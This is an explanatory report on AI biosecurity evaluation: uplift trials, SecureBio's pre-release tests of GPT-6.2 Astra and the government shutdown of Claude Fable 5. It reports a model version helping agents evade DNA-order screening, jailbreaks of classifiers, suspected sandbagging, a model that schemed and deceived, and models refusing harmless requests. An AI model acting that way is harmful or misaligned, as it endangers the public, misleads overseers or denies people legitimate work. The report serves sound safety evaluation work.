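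The developers accept in their own rules that an answer can be harmful even when its contents are public. OpenAI trained GPT-5 to withhold practical detail about growing or modifying self-replicating agents, even though much of that detail is in published papers and textbooks. Google told the Times that its newest models would no longer answer the "more serious" of the scientists' questions, including the request for the virus.

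The companies have a stronger argument when they say that an alarming text doesn't give its reader the ability to do what it describes. An expert who reads a protocol fills in missing steps without noticing and sees at once which suggestion is wrong. Experts also ask better questions, so some of what frightened Relman may have depended on Relman's own knowledge. A novice might get a vaguer answer, miss the mistake in it and spend a month on an experiment that could not work.

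The newspaper showed the transcripts to seven experts in virology and biosecurity. One of them, Moritz Hanke of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, called some of the proposed strategies for spreading infection "remarkably creative and realistic". Jens Kuhn, a bioweapons expert who once worked in one of the most secure laboratories in the United States, thought the logistical advice could help skilled biologists refine an attack, because turning a virus into a weapon is often harder for them than making it. Gustavo Palacios, a virologist at Mount Sinai in Manhattan, likened building a virus to reassembling a Swiss watch and doubted that an amateur could do it. But like Kuhn, he was concerned about experienced people using AI, The Star reported.

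### The Virology Capabilities Test

Part of the case for alarm rests on SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about practical problems in virology experiments. According to Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, each question in this kind of test comes with four to ten statements, and the model or person has to pick out all the true ones. Someone guessing at random would get at best one question in 16 right. The human experts, who had not seen the questions before, had 15 to 30 minutes for each one and could use any resource except AI models and colleagues.

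In 2025, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists, even on questions from the experts' own specialities. SecureBio has since tested newer models, including GPT-6.2 Astra before its release.

The baseline matters for the argument about public information because trained virologists with half an hour and a search engine chose the right answers about half as often as the model did. Even if all the information was on the internet, the experts couldn't easily find it or put it together in that time, and a novice would presumably have done worse.

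A question-and-answer test leaves out most of what happens in a laboratory. Whoever wrote the question has already worked out which details matter and described them in the correct terms, while a beginner looking at a dish of dying cells may not know what to ask. The test also ends with the answer, so nobody has to carry out the advice or keep experiments going for weeks. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) adds that experts can recognise a bad suggestion and work around it. A model could therefore score far above the experts and still be of limited use to someone without their training.

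Low scores on biology tests used to be evidence against danger, because a model that knew less virology than a virologist was unlikely to give a novice a virologist's abilities. Luca Righetti, in a post for METR (2026), points out that models now beat experts on most of these tests, so companies can no longer use low scores to rule out danger. High scores don't establish danger, though, for the reasons that Hong and colleagues give. At the think tank RAND, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, found that many test tasks no longer reveal anything new about the models. Recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that researchers associate with real-world risk. Researchers still don't know how well any of these scores predict success in a laboratory, and the Hewlett Foundation is paying for a study of this, according to the UVA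 School of Data Science's *Hewlett Foundation Awards $3.4M to Study AI and Biosecurity Risks*.

### 153 novices in a laboratory

The best direct evidence comes from a randomised trial run in the same summer as Relman's tests. Earlier hands-on studies had been short or had no more than ten participants. Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, recruited 153 people with at most two weeks' experience of the relevant laboratory techniques, most of them undergraduates. It randomly assigned 77 to use AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants came to the laboratory for four-hour sessions, five days a week, for eight weeks.

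Together, their tasks resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence. They had to measure liquids accurately, grow human cells, assemble DNA, produce a virus (of a kind used in gene therapy and not known to cause disease) and measure RNA. Active Site gave them goals but no instructions, and the list of available materials included some irrelevant ones.

The AI group could use any model from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The main ones were o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5, with GPT-5 available for the last two weeks. These models ran without safety classifiers, so the trial measured how much help they could give without that layer of protection. It bears on how much harm weak safeguards could allow, though it didn't test the safeguards Relman criticised.

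The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Active Site and a panel of forecasters each estimated the success rates before the results were known.

| Measure | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Core tasks, as the trial's planners assumed | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Core tasks, as forecasters predicted | 27.0% | 12.0% |
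| Core tasks, actual result | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Growing cells, actual result | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Almost everyone failed, and AI made no detectable difference to the main result. It did seem to help with growing cells. Among participants who attended nearly every session, 79.7% of the AI group succeeded at this, compared with 62.5% of the others, a statistically significant difference. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues divided the work into 22 steps and found that the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. When they pooled the tasks after the trial, their best estimate was that AI multiplied a novice's chance of success at a typical task by 1.4. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, and a value below 1 would mean that AI reduced the chance of success.

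Both groups of participants named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

This result gives the companies real support, because models of roughly the generation that alarmed Relman, running without classifiers, did not enable beginners to make a virus. But it addresses only part of his complaint. Active Site's participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the separate tasks into one project, and nobody asked them to plan an attack. Relman's chatbot had advised him on modifying a pathogen and choosing where to release it, and Kuhn thought such advice could matter most to people who already had laboratory skills.

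### How much the null result proves

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a sizeable effect. If AI had doubled a novice's odds of completing the core tasks, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. If AI had tripled the odds, the chance would have been 73%. The result therefore makes a very large effect unlikely but doesn't rule out a moderate one.

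One of the trial's two funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the companies that made the models. Each funder had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication, but neither funder had authority over how Active Site designed or ran the study. The funding probably didn't distort the result, because the researchers registered their plan in advance and the people who assessed the participants' work didn't know who had used AI.

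The natural explanation for the low success rates is tacit knowledge, skill that people learn by practice and find hard to put into words. Second Thoughts' *Tacit Knowledge* argues that AI can help less with building a weapon if the hard part is physical work that depends on feel and judgement than if it is finding information. On this view, better chatbots won't help novices much, because people can't learn these physical skills from text.

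Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak of SecureBio reply in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that people use “tacit knowledge” for skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that a beginner can learn pipetting and sterile technique in days with supervision, or weeks without it. Learning to diagnose a failure that no manual covers takes years. They argue that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only the basic skills, which thousands of students and hobbyists acquire. Their argument draws on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience rather than an experiment. It also depends on their claim about the simplest route, which they can hardly prove in public. But Active Site's results are consistent with part of their argument. More than half of the internet-only group learned to grow human cells, which the study's planners had expected to be hard because people usually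 learn it from a mentor.

A second look at the trial's records also weakens the idea that poor manual skill explains all the failures. In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reported in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* what they and colleagues at SecureBio and RAND had found in the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. To assemble the DNA, participants first had to choose the right fragments from a list, a task done entirely on a computer. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing correctly, but only 12 of them went on to succeed, which made the physical work look like the main obstacle.

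Many of the 56 had ordered both right and wrong fragments, then used the wrong ones. Only 29 made their final attempt with the right fragments and the right method, so the success rate at the physical stage may have been as high as 12 in 29 (41%), rather than the 12 in 56 (21%) first counted. Rodriguez and colleagues concede that the people with the wrong fragments might have failed anyway, but a good part of the failure still seems to have come from bad advice.

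This matters because a developer can fix a model's bad advice much more easily than a novice's inexperience. The 2026 models that Rodriguez and colleagues examined no longer made several of the consequential mistakes, and newer models also handled badly written questions better. The trial's reassuring result may therefore already be out of date. However, the reanalysis compared the models' advice and tested no new participants, so it doesn't show that novices using the newer models would succeed in the laboratory.

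### Better plans at a computer

Studies of planning and problem-solving have found much larger effects than the laboratory trial did. Zhang and colleagues gave 57 novices difficult biology problems to solve at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. People with access to several AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as people with only the internet. On three of the four tests that had an expert baseline, the novices with AI did better than the experts. The models were from the same period as those in Active Site's trial. Almost 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information from them despite the safeguards.

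Oddly, the models often did better alone than the novices did with their help. The novices were evidently asking poor questions or overruling good answers, so a determined person who learned to use the models properly might gain more than these averages suggest. But a 4.16-fold improvement from a low starting point can still leave performance weak, and answering questions correctly doesn't show that someone could produce a virus.

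UK AISI published its own results in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* highlighted the finding that non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely to write a workable protocol for recreating a virus as non-experts with only the internet. The institute also found that novices "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" with AI, and that models were more helpful than PhD-level experts when an experiment went wrong. The finding that novices can succeed doesn't quite contradict Active Site's trial. Five of Active Site's participants completed the core tasks without any AI, so some novices succeeding with it doesn't show how much it helped.

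Together, these results suggest that the models of 2025 made novices several times better at planning and answering questions, and perhaps slightly better at doing the work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review from September, likewise calls the evidence mixed and suggests that uplift may be greater for digital analysis than for physical work. It also suggests that people with basic university training in biology may benefit more than novices because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Active Site saw no sign that prior experience changed the effect, but it had excluded nearly everyone with enough experience to test the idea.

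### Why the same evidence leads to different advice

Some disagreement shrinks when experts see the same data. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* describes how superforecasters (people with unusually good records of prediction) and subject-matter experts tried to predict Active Site's results. After they saw the real results and each other's forecasts, the range of their estimates of biological risk narrowed notably. They also thought that if a future trial found fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. It makes sense that the risk would rise less than the uplift, because an attack takes more than laboratory skill and few people want to carry one out.

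But a developer deciding whether to release a model has to judge it before any trial has tested it. The Active Site study cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. By Righetti's count, companies launched four new frontier models while it was running. Developers usually have a few days or weeks between finishing a model and planning its launch. Righetti, a senior author of the trial, would like a trial about every six months, with question tests in between. Until that happens, people who expect newer models to help novices much more can cite the 2025 result, and so can people who expect a lack of hands-on skill to hold novices back.

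They may also have different attackers in mind. Nearly all the experimental evidence from laboratories concerns beginners, while Kuhn and Palacios were worried about people with training. The known cases partly support that worry. In August 2025, police in Gujarat, India, arrested a physician whom they accused of trying to extract the poison ricin for an attack. According to a lead investigator, he had sought advice from ChatGPT and Google's AI-powered search. OpenAI again responded that the information was already accessible online. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reported that in September 2026 Anthropic disclosed five cases in which people had used its models in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. Two of them involved research that makes dangerous viruses more capable. Anthropic said the cases showed that state actors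 of concern were getting round its access controls, but did not show that an attack with Claude's help was imminent.

No experiment could settle the matter completely. Steph Guerra, who leads RAND's work on AI and biology, told the Financial Times that researchers can't test biology from end to end, because they can't have someone build a bioweapon. In the same article, reprinted as The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence*, Relman acknowledged that scientists had not reached a consensus on the level of risk. He isn't claiming to have proof of danger, and the companies can't prove safety either. What a developer should do in the meantime depends on whether critics must show that a model would enable an attack or the company must show that it wouldn't. The existing trials fall well short of the first standard. They also fail to meet the second, which OpenAI effectively accepted when it gave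 GPT-5 a High rating without definitive evidence.

In the Times article, Esvelt wanted companies to block a wider range of biological information and share it only with approved users, but he didn't ask them to stop releasing chatbots. Sanderford said Anthropic already refused some harmless biological questions out of caution, and by September 2026 the company was redirecting most biology and chemistry requests from its leading model, Fable, to an older one. Both sides accept that some legitimate researchers will be refused, but they disagree about how many refusals are worth accepting for a small and uncertain reduction in risk.

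They can also differ over timing. Righetti argues that a company can tighten safeguards on a model it still controls if a later trial turns out badly, so a few months at higher risk may be tolerable when misuse is unlikely. He also wants companies to have strong safeguards ready before a trial shows they are needed. Someone who thinks a single attack could kill millions may find even those few months too long, whatever the 2025 trial found. Relman could make that case to the company that hired him, but he had no power to delay its release.

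## SecureBio's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra before release

Much more is public about the testing of GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, than about the chatbot that alarmed Relman. SecureBio found a weakness in the model's safeguards before release. OpenAI then supplied a version without that weakness, and SecureBio tested it. This is probably the best-documented case of an outside finding leading to a change in a model before its release. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives the dates and main figures.

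### Three weeks from access to release

OpenAI gave SecureBio access to the unreleased model on 26 October 2026, and SecureBio delivered its first findings on 30 October. On 6 November, OpenAI sent updated versions that it was considering for launch. SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, OpenAI released the model on 17 November, and SecureBio published its results on 2 December.

SecureBio's early findings mattered most because they reached OpenAI 18 days before the launch, which left time to change the model and have SecureBio test it again. If SecureBio had held them for the final report, OpenAI would have received them four days before the launch and would have had to choose between fixing the weakness and launching on time.

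### Why SecureBio tested several versions

When a chatbot declines a dangerous request, the user can't always tell whether the model refused or a classifier blocked the exchange. SecureBio separated the two by testing versions with the same underlying model but different safeguards.

One version, which OpenAI did not release, had no biological safeguards (neither classifiers nor trained refusals). Testers call such a model "railfree" or "helpful-only". Testing it gives a rough idea of what an attacker could get by defeating every safeguard, or by stealing the model's weights and removing its refusals. Another version kept the trained refusals but had the biological classifiers switched off, so any refusal had to come from the model itself. SecureBio also tested three configurations with the full safeguards that customers would encounter. These tests come closest to ordinary use, but when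 the classifiers block everything, the results don't show what the model would have done without them.

The weakness appeared in SecureBio's Advanced Screening Evasion test. Companies that make DNA to order screen their orders for dangerous sequences, and the test measures whether an AI agent can get round commercial screening software.

| Version of GPT-6.2 Astra | Safeguards running | Requests refused |
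|---|---|---|
| Railfree | None | 0% |
| Classifiers off, first version | Model-level refusal | 2.1% |
| Classifiers off, updated version | Model-level refusal | 100% |
| Full safeguards, three configurations | Model-level refusal and classifiers | 100% |

Earlier pre-release models, including GPT-6 Astra, had refused every request in this test with their classifiers off, but the first version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused almost none. In some cases it replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless one and kept helping. SecureBio accepted that this can reduce the direct risk, but pointed out that a user might be able to apply the same help to a dangerous sequence.

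GPT-6.2 Astra's railfree version scored 69.8% on the task, slightly below the 72.8% for GPT-6 Astra's. The new model was therefore about as capable of the task as the old one, but far more likely to comply with requests to do it. On a test of ability alone, it would have looked slightly safer, if anything.

### Why it mattered when the classifiers had blocked everything

Every version with full safeguards refused the task throughout the assessment. SecureBio still argued for action because a jailbreak may get past the classifiers, and a developer may switch them off for vetted users under trusted access.

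Invented numbers can illustrate how much protection the model's own refusals add. Suppose a jailbreak gets a request past the classifiers once in 100 attempts. If the model then refuses 2.1% of the requests that reach it, the attacker succeeds about once in 102 attempts, so the model's training adds almost no protection. If the model refuses 95%, the attacker succeeds once in 2,000 attempts. The gain would be smaller, though still worthwhile, if the two layers tend to fail on the same prompts.

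Nobody could have found this weakness from an ordinary account, because the same test on the public product would have produced only refusals. The first person to discover that the model behind the classifiers would help would have been someone who had just bypassed them.

It's harder to say how thoroughly OpenAI repaired the model. The updated version's perfect score shows that it refuses the requests in one test, but is weaker evidence about similar requests outside it. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of human control over AI, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to make sure such results are informative beyond the settings tested. A developer could also pass a test by training on its questions. SecureBio makes such a superficial repair harder to pass off by forbidding this training, giving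 developers only summary scores, and keeping some tasks entirely to itself so that it can compare a model's results on those tasks with its results on the others.

The problem may have extended beyond one test. According to OpenAI's system card, quoted by the commentator thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the company adjusted the refusal boundaries of both GPT-6.2 models after the models became easier to jailbreak. This may have been the repair that SecureBio prompted or a separate one.

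Refusal rates can also make a model look safer than it is. When SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 in April 2026, the model sometimes said it couldn't help and then gave part of the answer, and occasionally completed the whole task. In an older test of screening evasion, it refused only 23% of requests, wholly or in part. OpenAI's models were therefore not uniformly strict before GPT-6.2 Astra, and a refusal is weak evidence of safety unless someone reads the rest of the response.

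### Scores that leave out the refusals

With its classifiers off, the first version of GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test, roughly three percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra and far above the human experts. It did slightly better than GPT-6 Astra on questions about human pathogens, but worse on molecular biology and on a test of very specialised knowledge. SecureBio concluded that the model was highly capable but not a distinct step up.

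These scores are "refusal-corrected", meaning SecureBio excluded the questions the model refused. If a model refuses 60 of 100 questions and gets 30 of the other 40 right, its raw score is 30% and its refusal-corrected score is 75%. The raw score would understate the knowledge of a model that refuses many questions. The corrected score better reflects the model's knowledge, and so what a successful jailbreak might release, but it doesn't measure the help an ordinary user would get with the full safeguards in place.

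The correction can mislead when a model refuses most of a test. Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of SecureBio's questions on human pathogens, yet it outscored GPT-5.5 on the few it answered, which may have been unusually easy. In the GPT-5.5 system card, OpenAI addressed this problem on one of its own tests by publishing two scores, the original and one that counted every refusal as correct. The model's true level of knowledge should lie between them.

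No correction helps if a model recognises a test and deliberately underperforms, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing it was being tested than GPT-6 Astra had. Outside testers also disagreed about its biology results. Sequitur Research found large improvements, while SecureBio found a mixture of gains and losses. thezvi suspects sandbagging, though differences between the tests could explain the disagreement just as well. If thezvi is right, the capability scores are too low, which matters because OpenAI rates the model High in biology and has begun preparing for one that reaches Critical. Sandbagging doesn't explain the 2.1% refusal rate as easily, since a model trying to look safe would have refused more often.

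### Who pays, who sets the scope and who may publish

SecureBio's finding is credible only to the extent that SecureBio was free to report it. Under its published principles for all assessments, SecureBio asks some companies to cover the cost of the work and accepts no money for other assessments. It discloses which arrangement applied and never takes funding that depends on the results. This removes the most direct incentive to report favorable results, but a tester who hopes to be invited back still has a reason to be gentle, whether or not anyone pays.

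OpenAI suggested ways to get the best performance out of GPT-6.2 Astra, but SecureBio chose the methods. The developer still controls which versions it hands over and when. SecureBio can request a model without safeguards but cannot require one. If its access is too poor to judge a risk properly, SecureBio promises to say so in its public report.

SecureBio also writes that report itself. The developer sees the text first and can mark confidential business information for removal, but may not remove a result because it is unfavourable. SecureBio withholds anything that might help an attacker and states whether the omissions affect its conclusions. Relman's confidentiality agreement gave him far less freedom.

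Time is the tightest constraint on SecureBio's testing. It had 18 days between first access to GPT-6.2 Astra and its final report, and only one week for GPT-5.5. Three of its scientists spent about 22 hours in open-ended conversation with GPT-5.5 and found that harmless-sounding explanations sometimes weakened its refusals. They did not systematically test its resistance to jailbreaks, and SecureBio said it was uncertain whether a highly motivated user could get past the safeguards. OpenAI expects an attack to take weeks or months, but testers have to finish before the launch.

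SecureBio's principles expand on AEF-1, a shared standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. Transluce, a nonprofit research group, founded and chairs the forum, which is a network of outside testers. Transluce's *Governance* page gives the standard's full title as *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations* and dates it to 4 December 2025. As SecureBio applies it, the standard covers sufficient access, conflicts of interest, control over the analysis, openness about methods, and protection of sensitive information.

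SecureBio helped write AEF-1, and its full report on GPT-6.2 Astra reviews its own assessment against that standard. The review is still useful because readers who know the items on the checklist can see which ones are missing. However, AEF-1 is voluntary, and a poor result would carry no penalty.

AI Evaluator Forum has since asked for much more in *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter of 18 September about testers who work inside a company. The more than 100 people who signed it wanted testers to have the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, and to be able to speak directly to the board. They also wanted protection from retaliatory lawsuits and funding that would continue after an unflattering report. Companies would be allowed to redact findings only for a limited time and for a short list of reasons, such as security and customers'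 privacy.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that when testers work inside a developer, the company could undermine the assessment if it has too much control over their access, notes or records. It also suggests rotating testers so that they don't grow too familiar with the company. But new testers may lack the experience to interpret the results. SecureBio knew that a 2.1% refusal rate was alarming because it had given the same test to earlier models, and a newcomer might have thought the figure was normal.

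### Doubts about the testers themselves

Some critics think these rules miss the main problem. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that many of the forum's twelve member organisations are closely connected through funding from charities linked to effective altruism (a movement that tries to do the most good with its resources) and through staff who move between testers, funders and AI companies. One of his examples is Page Hedley, chief executive of Guidelight, who used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics and later worked for the grant-maker Longview Philanthropy.

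*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced every evaluation cited in 75 system cards to the organisation that ran it and to that organisation's funders. Of the 519 evaluations, 68% were internal. The same few outside organisations appeared repeatedly, and some of them had funding from developers whose models they helped to assess. A small set of philanthropic, corporate and government funders supported the field, and funding was more concentrated than chance would explain.

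None of this makes the Astra result doubtful, because SecureBio gave OpenAI an unwelcome finding and then published it in enough detail for OpenAI to contradict it if it were wrong. Shared funders are more likely to influence which questions testers ask. Testers with the same background and funders may all study engineered pandemics and neglect dangers that worry other people, and no rule about redactions would correct that. Bak-Coleman's objection is therefore a better argument for a wider range of testers than for ignoring the present ones.

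### No duty to respond

No rule required OpenAI to act on SecureBio's findings, so SecureBio's leverage was its freedom to publish them. OpenAI's own framework does not commit it to replying to testers, and AEF-1 sets conditions for an evaluation but does not require the developer to fix anything. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, says its members carry out outside assessments "where appropriate".

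OpenAI still had good reasons to respond. It already had a model that refused these requests, it was able to supply an updated version within a week of the first findings, and ignoring the report would have looked bad in December. A finding that required a three-month delay would have been a much better test of the arrangement.

An earlier SecureBio evaluation, of GPT-5.6 Sol, had a less satisfying outcome. The launch candidate correctly refused the screening task. After OpenAI released the model to a limited set of trusted organisations on 26 June 2026, SecureBio ran a broader test that mixes dangerous biological requests with harmless ones. The model answered 99% of the harmless requests correctly but refused only 66% of the high-risk ones, whereas the best models refuse over 90%. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* records no change by OpenAI in response. In it, SecureBio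 thanks the company's staff "for the opportunity" to test the model, as testers depend on the company for access.

Wider evidence suggests that companies rarely document fixes in public. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published on 18 November 2026, covers 449 reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations between March 2023 and August 2026. It identifies 179 findings that met its criteria for significant risk. For 154 of them (86%), it found no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly documented. It also found effects on policy for 40 of 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action.

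The 86% figure is an upper limit on how often companies did nothing, because they surely fix some problems quietly. A change counted as a response only if it was specific and the company itself announced it and linked it to the finding. By that standard, even the Astra repair would count only if OpenAI had publicly credited SecureBio's work. SecureBio's own account of the change would not be enough. Outsiders can't distinguish a quiet repair from inaction, so the figure is still a reasonable measure of how little the public can confirm.

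### Other warnings before release

UK AISI's work on ChatGPT agent in 2025 is the closest parallel to the Astra case. Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent* reports that the institute found seven universal jailbreaks and that OpenAI patched all of them before the July release. The newsletter's author knew of no earlier case in which a government body had directly made a model safer. OpenAI says that, starting in May, the institute repeatedly attacked prototypes and the company strengthened the safeguards between attacks, with meetings about once a week. The institute could therefore check repairs along the way, but it is less clear whether it attacked the exact configuration that OpenAI released.

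SecureBio tested a version of the same product without refusals. OpenAI reported in the system card that, partway through this testing, the agent stopped doing long chains of searches and reasoning and began answering after a single short step. Its scores on some questions fell below those of the older o3. A tester who started a few days later might have concluded that the new product was weaker than o3.

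In 2026, the British institute's experts developed a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours, The Decoder reported. The jailbreak produced forbidden answers to every malicious cybersecurity request that OpenAI had supplied for the test, including when the model worked as an agent over several turns. OpenAI then updated its safeguards. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that a configuration problem prevented the institute from verifying whether the final version worked.

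SecureBio did not test the final GPT-5.5 either. OpenAI acknowledged that the two versions SecureBio tested "differ slightly from the deployed model", and said SecureBio planned to repeat the tests after release. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, had what OpenAI called a representative launch version, along with one that refused less. SecureBio tested launch candidates of GPT-6.2 Astra until four days before its release. That is about as close to the final version as an outsider gets, but the public still relies on OpenAI to confirm that nothing important changed in those four days.

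Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, went further than any of these testers in 2025 when it advised Anthropic not to release an early version of Claude Opus 4. Its concern was that the model schemed and deceived, not that it knew too much biology. Anthropic released a later version that May and disclosed the advice in its system card. Apollo's advice applied only to the early version, so it was not a judgement on the model that customers received. The decision remained Anthropic's, as the Astra decision remained OpenAI's, but SecureBio's request was much easier to satisfy because a company can fix a refusal rate without delaying a launch, whereas advice not to release a model asks the company to give up the launch.

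### Developers that publish no outside assessment

xAI used to be the obvious example of a major developer with nothing from outsiders to show. When it released Grok 4 in July 2025, it published neither a system card nor safety results, and Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, called its handling of safety "completely irresponsible". It no longer belongs in that group. xAI now says that LatchBio and other outside testers assess its models before and after release, and LatchBio has published an analysis of Grok 4.6's biological safeguards. LatchBio found that Grok was better than the other models it tested at telling routine work from dangerous requests in viral engineering.

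In September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA signed a voluntary document that included a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", NPR reported. Testers told NPR that without uniform rules they still face an imbalance of power and possible conflicts of interest. A company can keep the pledge without publishing what the tester finds, so the pledge alone won't show which of the six released a model despite a warning like SecureBio's.

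## The government shutdown of Claude Fable 5

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the US government ordered the company to cut off every foreign national who used the model. Anthropic couldn't check its customers' nationality, so it switched the model off for everyone. The government had never before ordered an AI company to restrict one of its models, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*.

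The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, who had bypassed some of Fable's safeguards. Amazon told officials, who took Fable off the market within about a day. SecureBio, by contrast, could only tell OpenAI what it had found in GPT-6.2 Astra and then publish it.

### From the release to the shutdown

Anthropic released two versions of one underlying model on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the general public and had the strongest safeguards the company had used yet. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive security work. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Fable's safeguards had to keep that ability from the public, and the company doubled the number of researchers and engineers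 working on them in the month before launch.

Anthropic's staff, the US government, UK AISI and several private organisations spent thousands of hours in total attacking the safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), which the company published on the day of the shutdown.

That is a little less reassuring than it sounds. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), by the Washington think tank CNAS, points out that Anthropic's own documentation for Fable recorded a jailbreak by UK AISI. The institute developed it within hours for single exchanges and within days for longer work in which the model acts as an agent. CNAS doesn't say how many kinds of request it unlocked, so Anthropic may well have been right that it wasn't universal, but the statement of 12 June didn't mention the jailbreak.

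The most detailed account of what happened next is Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*. It relies heavily on unnamed sources close to Anthropic or the administration, and both groups had an interest in how the story was told. Times are US Eastern.

| Time | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday 11 June, night | Amazon calls officials to share its report | Unnamed sources, in Axios |
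| Thursday evening and Friday morning | At least five other companies also call senior officials | Reported by Axios, without a named source |
| Friday 12 June, early | Officials spend hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, and fail | Unnamed official, in Axios |
| 1 pm | The government gives Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down | Unnamed Anthropic source, in Axios |
| 5:21 pm | The export-control directive arrives | Anthropic, on the record |
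| About 10 pm | Users lose access to Fable | Reported by Axios, without a named source |

The two sides' accounts of Friday are hard to reconcile. The official described hours of discussion that morning, while the Anthropic source said the 1 pm call came with no details of the supposed threat. Both could be true if the officials spent the morning asking for a withdrawal without explaining why. Anthropic has said publicly that the directive contained no specific details of the security concern and that the government had offered only verbal evidence.

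Accounts differ on what the Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to do. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* says the demand was reportedly to bar foreign nationals, not to take the models down. The difference matters because a company can switch off a model in 90 minutes but can hardly build a nationality check for hundreds of millions of people in that time.

It is also unclear how many jailbreaks the government knew about. CNAS writes that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had jailbroken Fable, but Anthropic understood that officials had received only one potential jailbreak. Axios doesn't say what the other callers reported. If they found something worse than Amazon did, the case for the order would be much stronger than the public evidence suggests.

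Amazon's motives are unclear. It is a major investor in Anthropic, so it had money to lose from the shutdown. Its spokesperson said only that governments often ask the company about security risks and that it doesn't disclose those conversations.

Export controls were poorly suited to the job. The directive covered foreign nationals everywhere, including Anthropic employees and citizens of allied countries, but not Americans. If Anthropic had been able to verify nationality, an American criminal could have kept using the supposedly dangerous model while a German hospital's security team lost access. The order removed the danger officials were worried about only because Anthropic couldn't limit it to foreign nationals.

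### A margin of harmless requests

The argument over Amazon's finding is hard to follow without knowing how Fable's classifiers work. Anthropic published a description in July, after the model's return. The classifiers sort requests about computer security into four groups:

| Group | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
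| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw), finding flaws that other available models can't find | Block |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many, block a large fraction |
| Benign | Debugging, repairing known flaws, analysing malware | Allow |

Security professionals do everything in the high-risk group as part of their ordinary work, but Anthropic expects to keep blocking those activities until it has better ways to give access only to people it trusts.

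No classifier can separate these groups exactly, so Anthropic sets its classifier to block any request that doesn't look very clearly safe, including some that are probably harmless. Anthropic calls this extra blocking the safety margin, and it made Fable's margin much larger than that of any earlier model.

A hypothetical example shows why this helps against jailbreaks. Suppose the classifier scores each request's danger from 0 to 100, and all harmful requests score 60 or more. An attacker finds a way to lower any request's score by 10 by rewording it. If the classifier blocks everything that scores 60 or more, the attacker can now get answers to harmful requests that used to score between 60 and 69. If it blocks everything that scores 30 or more, the rewording unblocks only requests that used to score between 30 and 39, which are all harmless.

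This protection inconveniences ordinary users. *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, an article in the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, describes how its author asked Fable for recent literature on jailbreaks and set off the classifier, which passed the conversation to the older Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic expected such complaints and accepted them so that it could make the model's other abilities widely available.

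The design also means that someone can get past Fable's safeguards without reaching anything dangerous. Anthropic calls this a minor jailbreak and distinguishes it from a narrow harmful jailbreak, which unlocks a specific dangerous behaviour, and from a universal jailbreak. On 30 June it classed every jailbreak of Fable reported by then as minor.

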